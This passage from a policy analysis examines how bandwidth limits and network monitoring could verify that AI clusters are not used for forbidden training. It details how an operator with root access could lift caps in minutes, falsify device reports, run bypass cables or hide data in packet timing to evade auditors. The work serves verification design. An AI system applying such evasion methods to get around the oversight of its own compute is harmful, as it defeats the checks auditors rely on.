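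The best way to reduce false alarms is to watch only the settings the auditor cares about: the shapers, the ports that lead out of a pod, the routes and access lists that keep pods apart, the accounts that can change them, and the logging itself. Moving a customer's job between servers inside a pod affects none of these, so even a thousand moves a day need not produce an alert.

The operator would need approval before changing any protected setting. The request would list the device, the old and new values, the reason, and the change's start and end times. The auditor's software could apply the change to a model of the network, as described earlier, and check that the pods would still be separate. It could approve most requests within seconds, such as replacing a failed switch with an identical one with the same settings. A person would have to approve anything that loosened a limit, including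 the windows for loading models. After the change, the software would compare the device's new state with the request and update the baseline.

Emergencies need a separate rule, because an operator can't leave a service down while waiting for approval. The operator could be allowed to close a port or tighten a limit at any time and report it later. Opening a port or raising a limit without approval would be a violation even in an emergency, unless the two sides had agreed on the spare capacity in advance.

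Some changes will still have no clear explanation. Baker and colleagues suggest a graded response, in which the auditor could first ask for clarification, then move to a focused investigation, more intrusive checks on a small part of the system, a temporary pause of a cluster, and finally partial penalties. If a notice from one switch were missing, it would normally be enough to ask about it and check the byte counts. If the counts showed that the pod had sent 800 GB in the same minute, the auditor would have reason to ask for a pause.

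### The electricity grid's 35-day rule

North American power companies already have to check important computers for unauthorized changes under a mandatory standard from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes such standards for the grid. The current version, CIP-010-4, requires a company to record a baseline for each system that includes its operating system or firmware, other software, open network ports and security patches. For the systems whose failure would do the most harm, the company must check for changes to the baseline at least once every 35 days, and document and investigate any unauthorized changes.

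In March 2026, the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) issued an order, *Virtualization Reliability Standards* (2026), approving eleven standards modified to accommodate virtual machines, which administrators can create and delete in software. The revisions take effect on April 1, 2028, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves Virtualization CIP Reliability Standards and Definitions* (2026). The new version, NERC's *CIP-010-5*, drops the fixed list of baseline items that companies have to watch and focuses on changes that alter how a security control behaves, including changes to network access, logging, login methods, and whether an account is enabled. The 35-day interval stays the same.

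*CIP-010-5* is a sensible model for deciding what to watch in an AI cluster. It requires companies to authorize configuration changes and to verify afterward that they did not harm the security controls. For the most critical systems, companies must normally test a change before making it. A company can authorize an automated system to make changes, which would suit clusters whose controllers adjust the network all day.

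The new standard requires monitoring every 35 days "per system capability", a phrase that would be dangerous in an AI agreement. FERC's order addresses concerns that the phrase lets companies decide for themselves when they are exempt. An AI operator should not be able to exempt a switch by claiming the switch can't report its settings. The operator could replace the switch, or the auditor could place a traffic counter next to it.

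The 35-day interval is far too long, for the same reason as the intervals in the payment-card rules. An AI operator that chose the times of its own checks, as power companies do, could lift a limit just after one check and restore it just before the next. In those 35 days, it could complete half of a 70-day Llama run. Even in one minute, a 400 Gb/s port could send 3 TB, almost four uncompressed copies of the model.

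Besides the 35-day check, FERC has directed NERC to require security monitoring of traffic inside the networks of the most important grid systems (Federal Register, 2025). An AI cluster needs the same combination of periodic checks and monitoring, but much more often. It would be reasonable to collect byte counts every 15 seconds, send notices of changes immediately, and run comparisons of each device's protected settings at random times, at least once a day. Attestation can be less frequent because the start-up measurements change only when a device restarts. The auditor could ask for a quote after every restart and at random times in between.

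## Why an operator with root access can undo the limits in minutes

Most of these checks rely on reports from equipment that the operator administers. An operator normally has root access to its own switches and servers, meaning full control of their settings, software and logs. This is the basis of the main argument against limits that exist only as settings:

1. The equipment can run at full speed.
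2. Only a setting holds it back.
3. The operator must be able to change settings to run the cluster.
4. The same authority covers the software that reports the settings.

If all four are true, the operator can lift a limit at will and make its equipment report that nothing has changed. The argument is largely sound for a company or government that owns its cluster. But operators may not need all the authority they usually have, and lifting a limit is much easier than completing a large training run unnoticed.

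### One minute at full speed

A GB200 rack shows how much a short lapse is worth. According to NVIDIA, each of the rack's 18 trays has four 400 Gb/s network cards for the compute fabric, which makes 72 ports. The specifications in NVIDIA's *DGX GB200* give the same total. With every port open, the rack can send:

72 × 400 Gb/s = 28.8 Tb/s = 3.6 TB/s

3.6 TB/s × 60 s = 216 TB per minute

Moving 216 TB would take 20 days under Lucid Computing's cap of 1 Gb/s per rack, almost seven years at 1 MB/s, and about 55 years at 125 KB/s. The newer GB300 rack also has 72 compute-fabric cards, but NVIDIA's *Appendix B* lists the 800 Gb/s model, so one minute at full speed would move as much data as 40 days under Lucid Computing's cap.

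A training run could need the limits lifted for only a few minutes in total. In the earlier example of training Llama 3.1 405B with DiLoCo, each pod sends 810 GB about 1,950 times, or about 1,580 TB over the whole run. The 72 ports of a GB200 rack could carry that in just over seven minutes, spread over the months of training. In practice, the ports would be open for longer because a link takes a few seconds to start.

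A stricter cap doesn't stop an operator with root access from removing it. Once the operator does, the ports run at full speed, whether the cap was 1 Gb/s or 1 Mb/s.

### What the hardware allows

How much speed an operator can restore by changing settings depends on what hardware is installed. If the 72 compute-fabric ports are shut but still cabled, a few commands can restore all 3.6 TB/s. If the operator has removed the cables and optical modules, someone has to reinstall them at the rack, so settings are not the only limit on the equipment.

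A port running at a low speed may also support a higher one. The auxiliary port on NVIDIA's SN5600 switch, which could serve as a 1 Gb/s uplink, also supports 25 Gb/s. A copper port set to 10 Mb/s can usually run at 1 Gb/s, a hundred times faster. That is still a tiny fraction of what a rack's compute-fabric ports can carry, but it is enough for low-communication training.

### Who controls which settings

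Several kinds of administrator have authority over a cluster's network, and in a large company they may belong to different teams.

| Who | What they can change | What they can't change alone |
|---|---|---|
| Server administrator | The network card's driver and stored settings; monitoring programs on the server | Limits on the switch, or on a locked DPU |
| DPU administrator | The server's network interfaces and their rate limits | Limits on the switch |
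| Switch administrator | Port speeds, VLANs, routes, access lists and shapers | Limits on other devices |
| Administrator of the fabric controller | Partitions or settings across a whole fabric | The firmware's built-in rules |
| Vendor | The firmware itself, using its signing keys | Settings on a customer's device, unless the customer gives it access |

The fabric controller has the widest reach inside the data center. In NVIDIA's GB200 design, Unified Fabric Manager runs the InfiniBand network and NMX runs the NVLink switches. A person with full rights on either can change the boundaries of many pods without logging in to each device.

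A DPU can enforce a limit that someone with root access to the server can't lift. NVIDIA's *Modes of Operation* describes a "Zero Trust" mode in which the server can't take ownership of the network port, read the card's hardware counters or install new firmware. But the data center's administrator still controls the DPU through its processor or its management port, and can change the limit directly or turn Zero Trust off with one command and a power cycle.

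This mode suits a cloud provider that doesn't trust its customers. If the auditor suspected a customer and trusted the provider, settings would be a fairly dependable limit, because the suspect would have no authority over them. The mode doesn't help when the suspect owns the cluster. NVIDIA designs its SuperPOD clusters for customers who own and manage the hardware, and such a customer holds every kind of authority in the table except the vendor's.

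The vendor controls a device's firmware through cryptographic keys. A device with secure boot checks the vendor's signature before it runs any firmware, so an operator can change whatever settings the firmware offers but can't easily replace the firmware with its own. In principle, a vendor could write firmware that prevents the operator from raising a cap. Ordinary network firmware doesn't do this, because it is designed to carry out the owner's commands.

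### How long each change takes

NVIDIA's manuals mostly describe what a change interrupts, without giving a time in seconds. Most of the durations below are therefore estimates for an administrator who already has access and knows which setting to change.

| Limit | Ordinary change | Time and interruption | Trace it normally leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Port speed cap, or a closed port | Set a higher speed, or open the port | Seconds; a speed change briefly drops the link | New entry in the switch's history; higher count of link changes |
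| Speed mask in a network card | Store a new mask and reset the card | Minutes; driver restart or server reboot | New stored value; link drops |
| Access list | Replace a rule | Seconds; usually no interruption | New entry in the history; traffic on a path that should be empty |
| Shaper or policer | Raise the rate | Seconds; usually no interruption | New entry in the history; higher byte counts |
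| NVLink partition | Delete the partitions and create a larger one | Minutes; GPU reset or tray reboot | Interrupted jobs; changed partition list |

The slowest part of raising a port's speed is probably waiting for the link to come back up. *Review cabling and configuration considerations*, from the storage company NetApp, recommends a faster start-up setting for optical links that take more than five seconds to come up, so a healthy link presumably takes less time.

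Changing access lists and shapers doesn't require even that pause. By default, Cumulus Linux reserves half of the switch's rule memory so it can load a new access list while the old one is still working, then swap them. According to NVIDIA's *Netfilter*, the switch can also run without this reserve, but a change then interrupts traffic if too little memory is free. An administrator who edits the shaper settings file has to reload the switch's control service. Reloading doesn't affect traffic except in a few cases, such as a change to the switch's buffers, according to NVIDIA's *Quality of Service*.

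Network cards take longer to reconfigure. NVIDIA's *mlxconfig* calls for a server reboot before a changed setting can take effect. A separate tool, documented in NVIDIA's *mlxfwreset*, can often avoid the reboot by restarting the driver and resetting the card, although some firmware changes still require one. A script could do all of this in parallel across a rack of 18 trays.

Administrators can restore old settings without re-entering them by hand. NVIDIA's *Configuration Management*, a manual page for its InfiniBand switches, describes a numbered history of configurations, any of which an administrator can reapply with one command. This undoes the limits if the history includes the configuration from before them. The switches can also process a file of many changes as a single transaction. A full factory reset takes a few minutes and ends with a reboot.

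Vendors try to make every network change quick to apply and reverse because a bad one can take down a service. Cumulus Linux has a trial option that restores the old settings after ten minutes unless the administrator confirms the new ones. An auditor who wants a limit to be hard to reverse therefore needs something network equipment does not normally offer.

### The traces a change leaves

A switch that has not been tampered with keeps a record of each configuration change. On Cumulus Linux, this record includes the date, the user's name and whether the change came from the command line or another program. The switch also counts how often each link goes up or down. An operator who raised and then lowered a port's speed for each of 1,950 exchanges would restart the link 3,900 times and add about 7,800 to that count. A port that stays at one speed should show very few changes.

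But the switch stores these records locally, where the same administrator controls them. A factory reset erases the log files along with the settings unless the administrator chooses to keep them. Automatic backups are off by default, according to NVIDIA's *System Config*, and when they fill 512 MB the switch deletes the oldest. None of this is suspicious in ordinary use, but it means the auditor needs copies immediately.

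Even prompt copies are reliable only if the software that writes them is. Sarbakysh and Moskvin think an average developer could make their prototype hide a violation without much effort, and a team working for a state could do so more easily. Switches are harder to falsify than a small program on a server, but attestation usually misses settings changed after start-up.

The operator doesn't always control all the reporting. If another company owns the equipment at the far end of a cluster's outside connection, that company's byte counts don't depend on the operator's honesty. These counts are little help in monitoring training inside one building, though, because the operator usually owns both ends of every cable between its pods.

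### Facebook's 2021 outage

On October 4, 2021, Facebook (now Meta) accidentally showed how fast an administrator's command can change an entire network. Its data centers communicate over a backbone, a private network with tens of thousands of miles of fiber-optic cable. During routine maintenance, a command meant to assess the backbone's available capacity disconnected all of it, cutting off the company's data centers around the world (Facebook, 2021).

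Facebook had a tool meant to check such commands and block dangerous ones, but a bug kept it from stopping this one. Facebook's DNS servers, which the rest of the internet uses to find its sites, then automatically withdrew their routes because they could no longer reach the data centers. The company said "all of this happened very fast."

Recovery was much slower. The outage lasted about six hours, according to the summary of *How We Drained Every Backbone Router Simultaneously*, a talk by Meta reliability specialist Richard (2022). The normal network and the separate management network were both down, so engineers had to travel to the data centers. Once inside, they needed extra time to get past protections that make the routers hard to modify even with physical access.

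Outside experts were unimpressed by Facebook's safeguards. In *What Caused the Facebook Outage?* (Communications of the ACM), Fred Cohen, who runs a security consultancy, says that no single act should have such large consequences and that critical systems need backups because all tools have bugs. Facebook declined to tell the magazine more about the audit tool.

The Facebook outage is good evidence that one command can alter a network of any size, and that an automatic check inside the operator's own systems can fail when it is needed. Facebook wanted its check to work, but an operator under audit might want a similar tool to fail. An auditor who relied on that tool to block forbidden changes would therefore have to trust the operator.

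The comparison is imperfect because the command closed links, while an operator evading a limit would have to open them and get both ends to run at the higher speed. Users also wouldn't notice an operator lifting a bandwidth cap, whereas the outage was obvious because services used by billions of people stopped working.

### How much authority an operator needs

Facebook's engineers needed wide authority to maintain the backbone and to repair it after the outage. But the company had deliberately made its equipment harder to modify, and it considered the added security worth the delay this caused in the repair. So a large operator can accept limits on what its own staff can change when it thinks the security justifies slower repairs.

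An AI operator has a similar choice. Its staff have to replace failed trays, move jobs between servers and fix broken links every day, but few of these tasks involve raising the limit on a pod's uplink. Someone else could control that limit without preventing most daily work. The claim that operators need full authority therefore mostly describes how clusters work today, and attempts to take control of the settings away from the operator depend on changing how clusters work.

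The change could slow recovery in emergencies. If the device that held the limit failed, the operator might have to wait for the auditor before reconnecting the pod. Facebook could send its own engineers to its data centers during its six-hour outage, but an operator waiting for an inspector from another country could be offline for much longer.

### Lifting a limit is only the start

An operator can lift a limit in minutes, but the training it was meant to prevent takes much longer. Even with no limit, the Llama run would take its 120 pods about 70 days, so an auditor who noticed the change within a day could object before the run was 2 percent complete.

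Larger clusters leave auditors less time to act. NVIDIA's biggest GB300 design has about 1,000 racks and roughly twelve times the peak computing power of those 120 pods. If training scaled up perfectly, which it wouldn't, the cluster could repeat the Llama run in about six days. A model that needed ten times as much computation would still take about two months. An auditor of a very large cluster must therefore be able to detect and respond to a violation within a day or two.

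Removing the limits is harder for an operator who wants to stay hidden. It has to lift them for every exchange on every pod, about 234,000 times over the Llama run. A script can do this, but even a small chance of detection each time would add up, unless root access let the operator falsify every report.

People's behavior is harder to change than network settings. A single administrator could lift the caps but could not train a large model alone. Researchers have to prepare the data and watch the run for months, while other staff have to explain why thousands of GPUs are serving fewer users than they should. Baker and colleagues count whistleblower programs, interviews with staff and national intelligence as three separate layers of verification. These layers need little new technology, and Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programs ready to put in place. It is unclear how well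 the three layers would work, because that depends on how many people are involved and how loyal they are.

### Careless operators, cheating companies and states

Configuration limits work best against carelessness. A technician might open an uplink to load a model and forget to close it, or install a replacement switch with its factory settings unchanged. The operator has no wish to hide the mistake, so the equipment's reported settings are accurate, and routinely comparing them with the required settings reveals the problem. Root access helps here because the operator can fix the setting in a minute.

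A company that decides to cheat controls both the limits and the reports, so the auditor can't treat a clean report as proof. The company still takes a serious risk, because it has to involve employees who may later quit, sue or talk to a journalist. In a country with working courts, investigators could also seize its records. If the company had signed a statement that its reports were accurate, as the prototype's procedure requires, it couldn't easily claim afterward that it had misunderstood the rules.

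The case for using network settings as a first step is roughly that companies in one country could adopt them cheaply and soon, although the security is weak. Sarbakysh and Moskvin accept that trade-off. They call their software-only version trivially spoofable and unfit for production, yet they describe network limits as a promising approach and urge others to develop them. Reports of traffic volume also reveal little about a company's models or customers, which makes it easier for companies to agree to provide them voluntarily.

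A voluntary trial could be useful even if nobody could rule out cheating. It would show how much bandwidth commercial serving uses, how often operators need exceptions, and how many false alarms an auditor has to handle. Experiments on four GPUs can't show these things. But a government might mistake a successful trial with cooperative companies for evidence that the limits would hold against an uncooperative one.

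Network settings offer very little protection against a state determined to cheat. A government can order engineers to change the settings and falsify the reports, and it can threaten anyone who might reveal the truth. It may also have influence over a domestic vendor that holds the firmware keys, so a rival would have little reason to trust even a genuine signature. Baker and colleagues want verification to work against states that try to conceal violations, and by that standard a cap that the suspected state can lift and report on by itself is hardly better than a promise. Two governments that already trusted each other somewhat might still find the cap worthwhile, because it would catch honest mistakes and give them a routine reason to exchange information.

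## Taking the settings out of the operator's hands

A limit restrains an operator only if the operator can't lift it alone. The least intrusive option keeps the limits in the cluster's existing switches but requires the auditor's consent to change them. More intrusive options put the limits in a device the auditor controls, or remove the hardware that could exceed them. All of these options rely to some degree on physical inspection, because a technician can bypass almost any network limit by adding a cable.

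### Changes that need two signatures

Under joint control, the operator writes each proposed change as a file and signs it with a cryptographic key. The change might raise one pod's shaper to full speed from 2:00 to 2:10 a.m. so the pod can load a new model. If the auditor agrees, it signs the same file. A separate computer, the change server, checks both signatures, logs in to the switch, makes the change and reverses it at 2:10.

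Ordinary switches accept commands from anyone who logs in as an administrator, without checking for two signatures, so the change server has to be the only holder of the switches' passwords. The two sides would inspect the server's software together and then lock the server in a sealed cabinet. Alternatively, each side could know half of every password, so that both had to be present to log in, and no server would be needed. That would suit a limit that changes twice a year, but not one that is relaxed every 48 hours to load models.

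Every other route into the switches needs the same protection. NVIDIA's *Networking Physical Topologies* puts the management ports of the switches and DPUs on the same out-of-band network as the small controllers that administrators use to restart servers. Staff use those controllers all day, so requiring two signatures for the whole network would be unworkable. The protected switches could instead have their own management cables, leading only to the change server. Someone also has to seal the console port found on most switches, because a technician can plug a laptop directly into it.

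When the switches are jointly controlled, the operator's server administrators still control the network cards. This is acceptable if every link out of the pod is capped or closed at the switch end.

Once both sides have signed, a change takes seconds. An operator acting alone has to send somebody to the switch. On some models, a technician at the console port can restart the switch in a recovery mode and edit its settings without a password, perhaps in 15 minutes. The restart interrupts the switch's reports, and the technician has to break a seal. Moving the pod's cable to an unprotected switch is quicker. The old port then goes dead, which the auditor should notice, but an additional cable to the second switch might be visible only to a camera or an inspector.

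The equipment for joint control is cheap, but the auditor needs about five people per desk to answer requests at any hour. Joint control also adds a risk of deadlock, because an auditor could keep a pod offline by refusing to sign, perhaps to gain leverage in an unrelated dispute, and the loss of one key could lock both sides out. To avoid this, the two sides could give a third key to a neutral body and accept any two of the three. The operator and the neutral body could then raise a limit over the auditor's objection, so the auditor would have to trust that body.

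### DPUs and the limits of "zero trust"

A DPU in each server can enforce the limit without letting that server's administrator change it. In the zero-trust mode described earlier, the cloud provider controls the DPU, not the customer renting the server. Netris, whose software sets up DPUs this way, says operators "retain full control over network isolation and policy enforcement".

That is the wrong way round for an auditor whose suspect is the provider, because the provider can still raise the limit in minutes.

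The auditor could take over the provider's role by holding the DPUs' passwords and management connections. But in current racks, most of the traffic bypasses the DPU. In NVIDIA's *Node Configurations*, each GB300 tray has four separate cards for the compute fabric, and the server controls those cards. The operator would have to disconnect them or have the limit enforced at the switches they connect to.

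NVIDIA's newer Vera Rubin racks may close this gap. They include a system called BlueField Astra, in which the DPU has dedicated connections to the tray's compute-fabric cards and, according to NVIDIA, also manages them. Whoever controls the DPU would then control the settings for both networks. NVIDIA designed this system, too, for cloud providers, so it would make transferring control to an auditor simpler, but the transfer would still have to be arranged.

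The operator also needs its DPUs for other work. NVIDIA describes the current model as a platform for networking, storage and security, and a cloud provider may reconfigure it whenever a customer arrives or leaves. If only the auditor has the password, the operator needs the auditor's help with these routine changes. If both have access, the auditor has to be sure that the operator's software can't change the limit.

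A second DPU used only to enforce the limit avoids the conflict. AMD offers a "bump in the wire" mode for its Salina DPU, in which the card sits between the server and the network and draws only power from the server. The server needs no driver or other software for the card, and administrators manage it over the network. The lack of a data connection to the server also protects the operator. A card with an ordinary data connection may be able to read the server's memory, and few companies would let an auditor control such a card.

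### Amodo's tray-level prototype

Amodo's 2026 prototype uses DPUs to limit the bandwidth of each compute tray. Sarbakysh and Moskvin call it a success and take it as support for bandwidth limits in general, but they don't give the rate it enforced or say whether anyone tried to defeat it. The prototype shows that the idea can be built, but not how well it would resist an operator's attempts to bypass it.

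Limiting each tray has a weakness in racks whose trays share NVLink. The GPUs can pass data to one another without going through a DPU, so all 18 trays could send their updates out through the tray with the weakest limit. If the operator defeated a single DPU, that tray's front-end ports could carry Llama's 810 GB of gradients in about 16 seconds. The auditor therefore has to secure all 18 DPUs to get the protection that one device on the rack's uplink would give. NVIDIA's largest GB300 design has 1,024 racks, so the auditor would have to secure 18,432 DPUs.

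Tray-level limits make more sense for eight-GPU servers that are each their own pod, because only the network connects them. In either case, an operator that doesn't hold the passwords has to replace the DPU to remove the limit. That might take an hour per tray, during which the tray would be offline. The new card would have a different serial number and couldn't produce the old card's attestation.

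### A separate limiter on the uplink

AMD also describes putting several DPUs in one appliance shared by a group of servers, as a cheaper option where bandwidth and delay matter less. This applies to a pod's uplink, which is meant to be slow. A limiter there can be a sealed box with two network ports that passes data at the agreed rate and does nothing else.

The box can be built with hardware that is not much faster than its limit. If its ports run at 10 Mb/s, it can't pass more than 1.25 MB/s, even if the operator breaks into its software. A shaper on a 400 Gb/s switch port lacks this protection, because one wrong setting lets traffic through at full speed. But a slow box can't speed up to load models, so the pod needs either a second, closely guarded route for weights or a device such as the one Scher and Thiergart propose, which has a physical switch between low and high speeds.

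The box also has to cut the connection if it loses power. Some commercial devices that sit in the middle of a cable instead join their two ports directly when the power fails, to keep the network running. An operator could defeat a limiter that did this by unplugging it.

Who can check the box matters more than who builds it. An auditor will not trust a box from the operator, and the operator will worry that a box from the auditor copies its data. Encryption removes much of the operator's worry. Sarbakysh and Moskvin note that all the traffic through a limiter could be encrypted, since the device only has to count bytes. For network taps, which raise the same problem, Cankaya recommends published designs and teardowns to reassure the operator, and tamper-evident enclosures and cameras to reassure the auditor.

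Teardowns work best if the operator picks the limiters. Suppose the auditor delivers 100 limiters and has secretly altered five of them. If the operator chooses 30 at random and takes them apart, it has an 84 percent chance of finding at least one altered limiter. If it finds none, it can install the remaining 70 with more confidence, although a teardown may not reveal a change inside a chip.

An operator acting alone could run a cable around the limiter in a few minutes. If the operator takes the limiter out of the path, traffic through it stops and the auditor can tell, but if the operator leaves it in place and adds a second cable beside it, its counters look normal. Detecting the second cable requires seals, cameras and site visits, which are among the less developed parts of the field. A limiter needs the same physical security as a network tap and the same checks that it is installed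 correctly. According to Lucid Computing, Amodo's tracker of progress in verification technology grades both of these as "not on track" for taps.

The boxes should be cheap, because a limiter for 1 Gb/s or less needs only ordinary parts. If each cost $5,000, two for every rack in the largest GB300 design would cost about $10 million, a small fraction of the billions the cluster is worth. Inspectors and cameras would probably cost more than the boxes over a few years.

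### Two limiters in series

Each side could make its own limiter and connect the two one after the other. Data then leaves the pod at the lower of the two rates:

actual limit = min(operator's limit, auditor's limit)

Neither side can raise the rate by itself. But the auditor gains almost nothing from the operator's limiter, because the operator can open it at any time. The auditor still relies on its own limiter alone.

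The second limiter mainly protects the operator. If the auditor's intelligence service, or a thief who broke into the auditor's systems, lifted the limit on the auditor's box to copy a model's weights quickly, the operator's box would still slow the transfer. Having two boxes also helps a third country that distrusts both sides but doubts they would conspire, since at least one box should then be enforcing the limit.

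An operator can also check the auditor's box without opening it. A limiter should send out only packets it has received, though it may delay them. The operator can put an optical splitter, which diverts part of the light, on the fiber at each side of the box and compare what goes in with what comes out. It would then notice if the box added or altered anything. Cankaya proposes splitters on the outputs of network taps for this purpose. This check lets the auditor use processors that only the auditor trusts, so the two governments don't have to set up a chip supply chain that both accept. Cankaya and colleagues apply the same principle to a gateway on a data center's outside links. The gateway records traffic without limiting it, but is otherwise the closest published design to a pair of limiters.

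Two boxes in series fail more often than one. If each is out of service 0.1 percent of the time, or about nine hours a year, the pair is out for nearly 18 hours a year. A spare pair in parallel would prevent most of that downtime but would double the permitted bandwidth, unless the boxes let only one pair carry traffic at a time.

### Slower cards and missing cables

The operator could also give up the equipment that makes fast communication possible. Unplugging the cables between racks is simpler than switching to slower network cards, which requires opening every tray. Current cards also have minimum speeds far above any useful limit. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* lists unplugging cables, along with simple bandwidth limiters, among the measures that a company or government might take in a hurry.

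Removing cables prevents the operator from restoring links through software, but staff can still plug the cables back in. NVIDIA lists 72 optical modules for the switch end of one GB300 rack's compute links, each with a cable to a GPU's card. Restoring all the compute links for 120 racks would therefore mean plugging in 8,640 cables, which would take 20 people about seven hours at a minute per cable. DiLoCo needs only one fast cable per rack, because a single 800 Gb/s port can send 810 GB in eight seconds. One technician could plug in those 120 cables in two hours.

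An inspector therefore has to find every fast cable, because missing one per rack would be enough to exceed the limit. The search is easier if the operator has also removed the modules, since an empty socket is easy to see and can't carry a signal. If the modules and cables are in a warehouse that the auditor watches, the operator has to buy new ones to restore the fast links, which could delay it by days or weeks and leave purchase records.

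Unplugging costs almost nothing in equipment, but, like a port cap, it stops the operator from moving idle GPUs back to training. It may also make failed racks slower to replace, because an inspector must approve each new connection.

### The H800

The most durable limit is one built into the chip, and this has a precedent. In October 2022, the US government restricted exports to China of chips that combined high computing power with a data rate to other chips of 600 GB/s or more. NVIDIA responded with the H800, a version of the H100 with its NVLink bandwidth cut from 900 to 400 GB/s, counting both directions. The H800 kept the H100's speed on the 16-bit and 8-bit arithmetic that AI training uses.

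The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s and described the work in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). The model has 671 billion parameters, of which it uses 37 billion for each token, and it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The whole process took 2.788 million GPU-hours, or about 57 days on the full cluster. On DeepSeek's tests, V3 performed about as well as the leading closed models of the time.

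DeepSeek designed the training around the slower links. Each server held eight GPUs joined by NVLink, and InfiniBand joined the servers at 50 GB/s per GPU. DeepSeek put the usable NVLink speed at 160 GB/s, about 3.2 times as fast. It sent each token to experts on at most four servers. A token crossed InfiniBand once to reach a server, and NVLink then carried it to the GPUs that held the chosen experts. DeepSeek also avoided tensor parallelism, which depends most heavily on NVLink, and scheduled the computation so that most communication ran at the same time. Communication used 20 of the 132 processing units on each GPU, although an H100 cluster would also have needed some for this purpose.

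DeepSeek's engineers had good reason to restore the missing bandwidth and the skill to write very low-level code for the chip, but their account describes several ways to work within the limit and none to remove it. By contrast, an administrator can lift a cap on a switch port with one command. DeepSeek's account doesn't prove that nobody could unlock an H800, and a company that had done so might not say so publicly. Vendors' limits have also failed. In 2021, NVIDIA halved the speed at which its RTX 3060 graphics card could mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum, then accidentally removed the limit for some users by releasing a test version of its driver.

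The H800 also shows that a modest cut doesn't prevent frontier training. NVLink ran at 44 percent of its former speed, and the links between servers kept their full speed. A group of 128 H800s could still send 6.4 TB/s to the rest of the cluster. Lucid Computing's cap of 125 MB/s on a pod that size would be about 51,000 times lower, and Scher and Thiergart's 125 KB/s about 51 million times lower. V3's success is therefore a strong argument against limits that make training inconvenient, but it provides little evidence about limits that almost cut pods off from one another.

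The US government had reached a similar conclusion before DeepSeek trained V3. In October 2023, it dropped the data rate from its thresholds and restricted the H800 based on its computing power alone.

A chip for a real inference-only regime would need fast links to a few neighbors and almost none to anything else, as in the "fixed set" that Kulp and colleagues proposed. The manufacturer would set these limits, and the operator would have to modify or replace the chips to get around them. But designing and producing the chips would take years, and the rule would not affect the millions of chips already in use. It would also create a new risk by making everyone depend on the manufacturer. A government that could order it to make unlocked chips for domestic use would gain an advantage that rivals might not detect.

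### Recording traffic instead of restricting it

Network taps record hashes of the traffic on a link without slowing it. The operator can still train a forbidden model, but the training should be detectable from the record.

Unlike bandwidth limits, taps let prefill and decode pods keep a fast link between them, because the auditor can check whether cached data or gradients crossed it. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* describes one way to check traffic. All of it passes through the auditor's device, which records commitments to the encrypted data. The auditor then picks an output at random, and the operator has to show that a permitted computation on the recorded inputs predicts it well. A better prediction leaves less room in the output for hidden results from other work.

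Cankaya's 2026 note estimates that taps on the links between a data center and the outside world would add less than 0.01 percent to the cost of the data center, because those links are few and fairly slow. Optical taps on the internal links would add about 0.2 to 1.5 percent. For a $10 billion data center, that is less than $1 million for the outside links and $20 million to $150 million for the internal ones. Cankaya's target is below 5 percent of the cost of the monitored computing, and ideally below 1 percent, so the top of the range meets the target but exceeds the ideal.

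The internal estimate depends on sampling because there is too much traffic to record in full. Cankaya expects auditors to start with some of the links and record a random selection of the traffic. Copper links, such as those inside a rack, are harder to tap. Light in a fiber can be split with a simple passive part, but a copper signal has to be received and sent again. This requires either a change to the vendor's switch chips or an extra chip in the cable, which adds a delay of about 60 billionths of a second or more at each step. Cankaya expects at least a year of work before anyone could manufacture such taps.

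Amodo's *Network Traffic Hashing* tested how much equipment the hashing needs. A server with 32 processor cores could keep up with a 400 Gb/s link if the packets were of ordinary size or larger, but not if they were all the smallest size the standard allows, in which case up to 595 million could arrive each second. A DPU would have been cheaper and smaller, but its hashing hardware reached only about 162 Gb/s because every packet had to enter and leave the card's memory. Amodo concludes that its servers are unlikely to be acceptable where an auditor has to monitor 10,000 links or more.

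NVIDIA's biggest GB300 design has 73,728 compute-fabric links, each twice as fast as the one Amodo tested. Monitoring its 1,024 racks of GPUs with one server per link would take about 3,500 more racks, since each server fills two of the 42 slots in a standard rack. Cankaya's estimate is plausible only with dedicated chips. Stock exchanges already use taps built on programmable chips called FPGAs, which Cankaya says can handle 800 Gb/s, and Amodo intends to try them next.

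A bandwidth limit would make the recording far easier. If every rack in that design had an uplink capped at 1 Gb/s, the 1,024 uplinks would together carry about 1 Tb/s, which three of Amodo's servers could hash if the packets weren't too small. The record would also let an auditor ask what a pod had sent within its allowance, which is one thing the limit alone doesn't show.

The operator can still evade taps by hiding information in the timing of packets or in unused parts of their headers, or by sending data over an untapped cable. Someone in the room can remove a tap in minutes, but that leaves a gap in the record, while an untapped cable leaves no trace in it. The auditor's equipment could also leak the operator's data, and the operator has to keep enough of the original traffic to answer later questions.

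### The options compared

The times below are estimates for an operator acting without the auditor's consent. When separate hardware enforces the limit, the settings mainly serve to keep traffic on the right path.

| Option | Who holds control | Time to reverse | Trace | Main cost or new risk | Role left for settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-signature changes | Both sides | Minutes, at the switch | Restart, broken seal or moved cable | Auditor on call; deadlock | They are the limit |
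| DPU run by the operator | Operator | Minutes | Records the operator controls | Little cost; no restraint on the operator | They are the limit, but only for tenants |
| DPU run by the auditor | Auditor | About an hour per tray | Tray offline, new serial number | Many devices to secure; auditor's access to servers | They are the limit, on the auditor's device |
| Auditor's limiter on the uplink | Auditor | Minutes, with a cable around it | Perhaps only on camera | One box per pod; possible leaks | Steer all traffic to the limiter |
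| Two limiters in series | Each side holds one | Minutes, with a cable around both | Perhaps only on camera | More outages | Steer all traffic to the limiters |
| Missing cables and modules | Whoever controls the room | Hours; longer if parts are off site | New cables, purchase records | No switching back to training | Keep unused ports shut as a backup |
| Chips with reduced interconnect | Manufacturer | No known method for the H800 | Altered or replaced chips | Years to produce; reliance on the manufacturer | Limit the links that remain |
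| Network taps | Auditor | Minutes, but there is no limit to lift | Gap in the record, or none for an untapped cable | Under 0.01% of data-center cost outside, 0.2 to 1.5% inside | Keep traffic on tapped links and reduce its volume |
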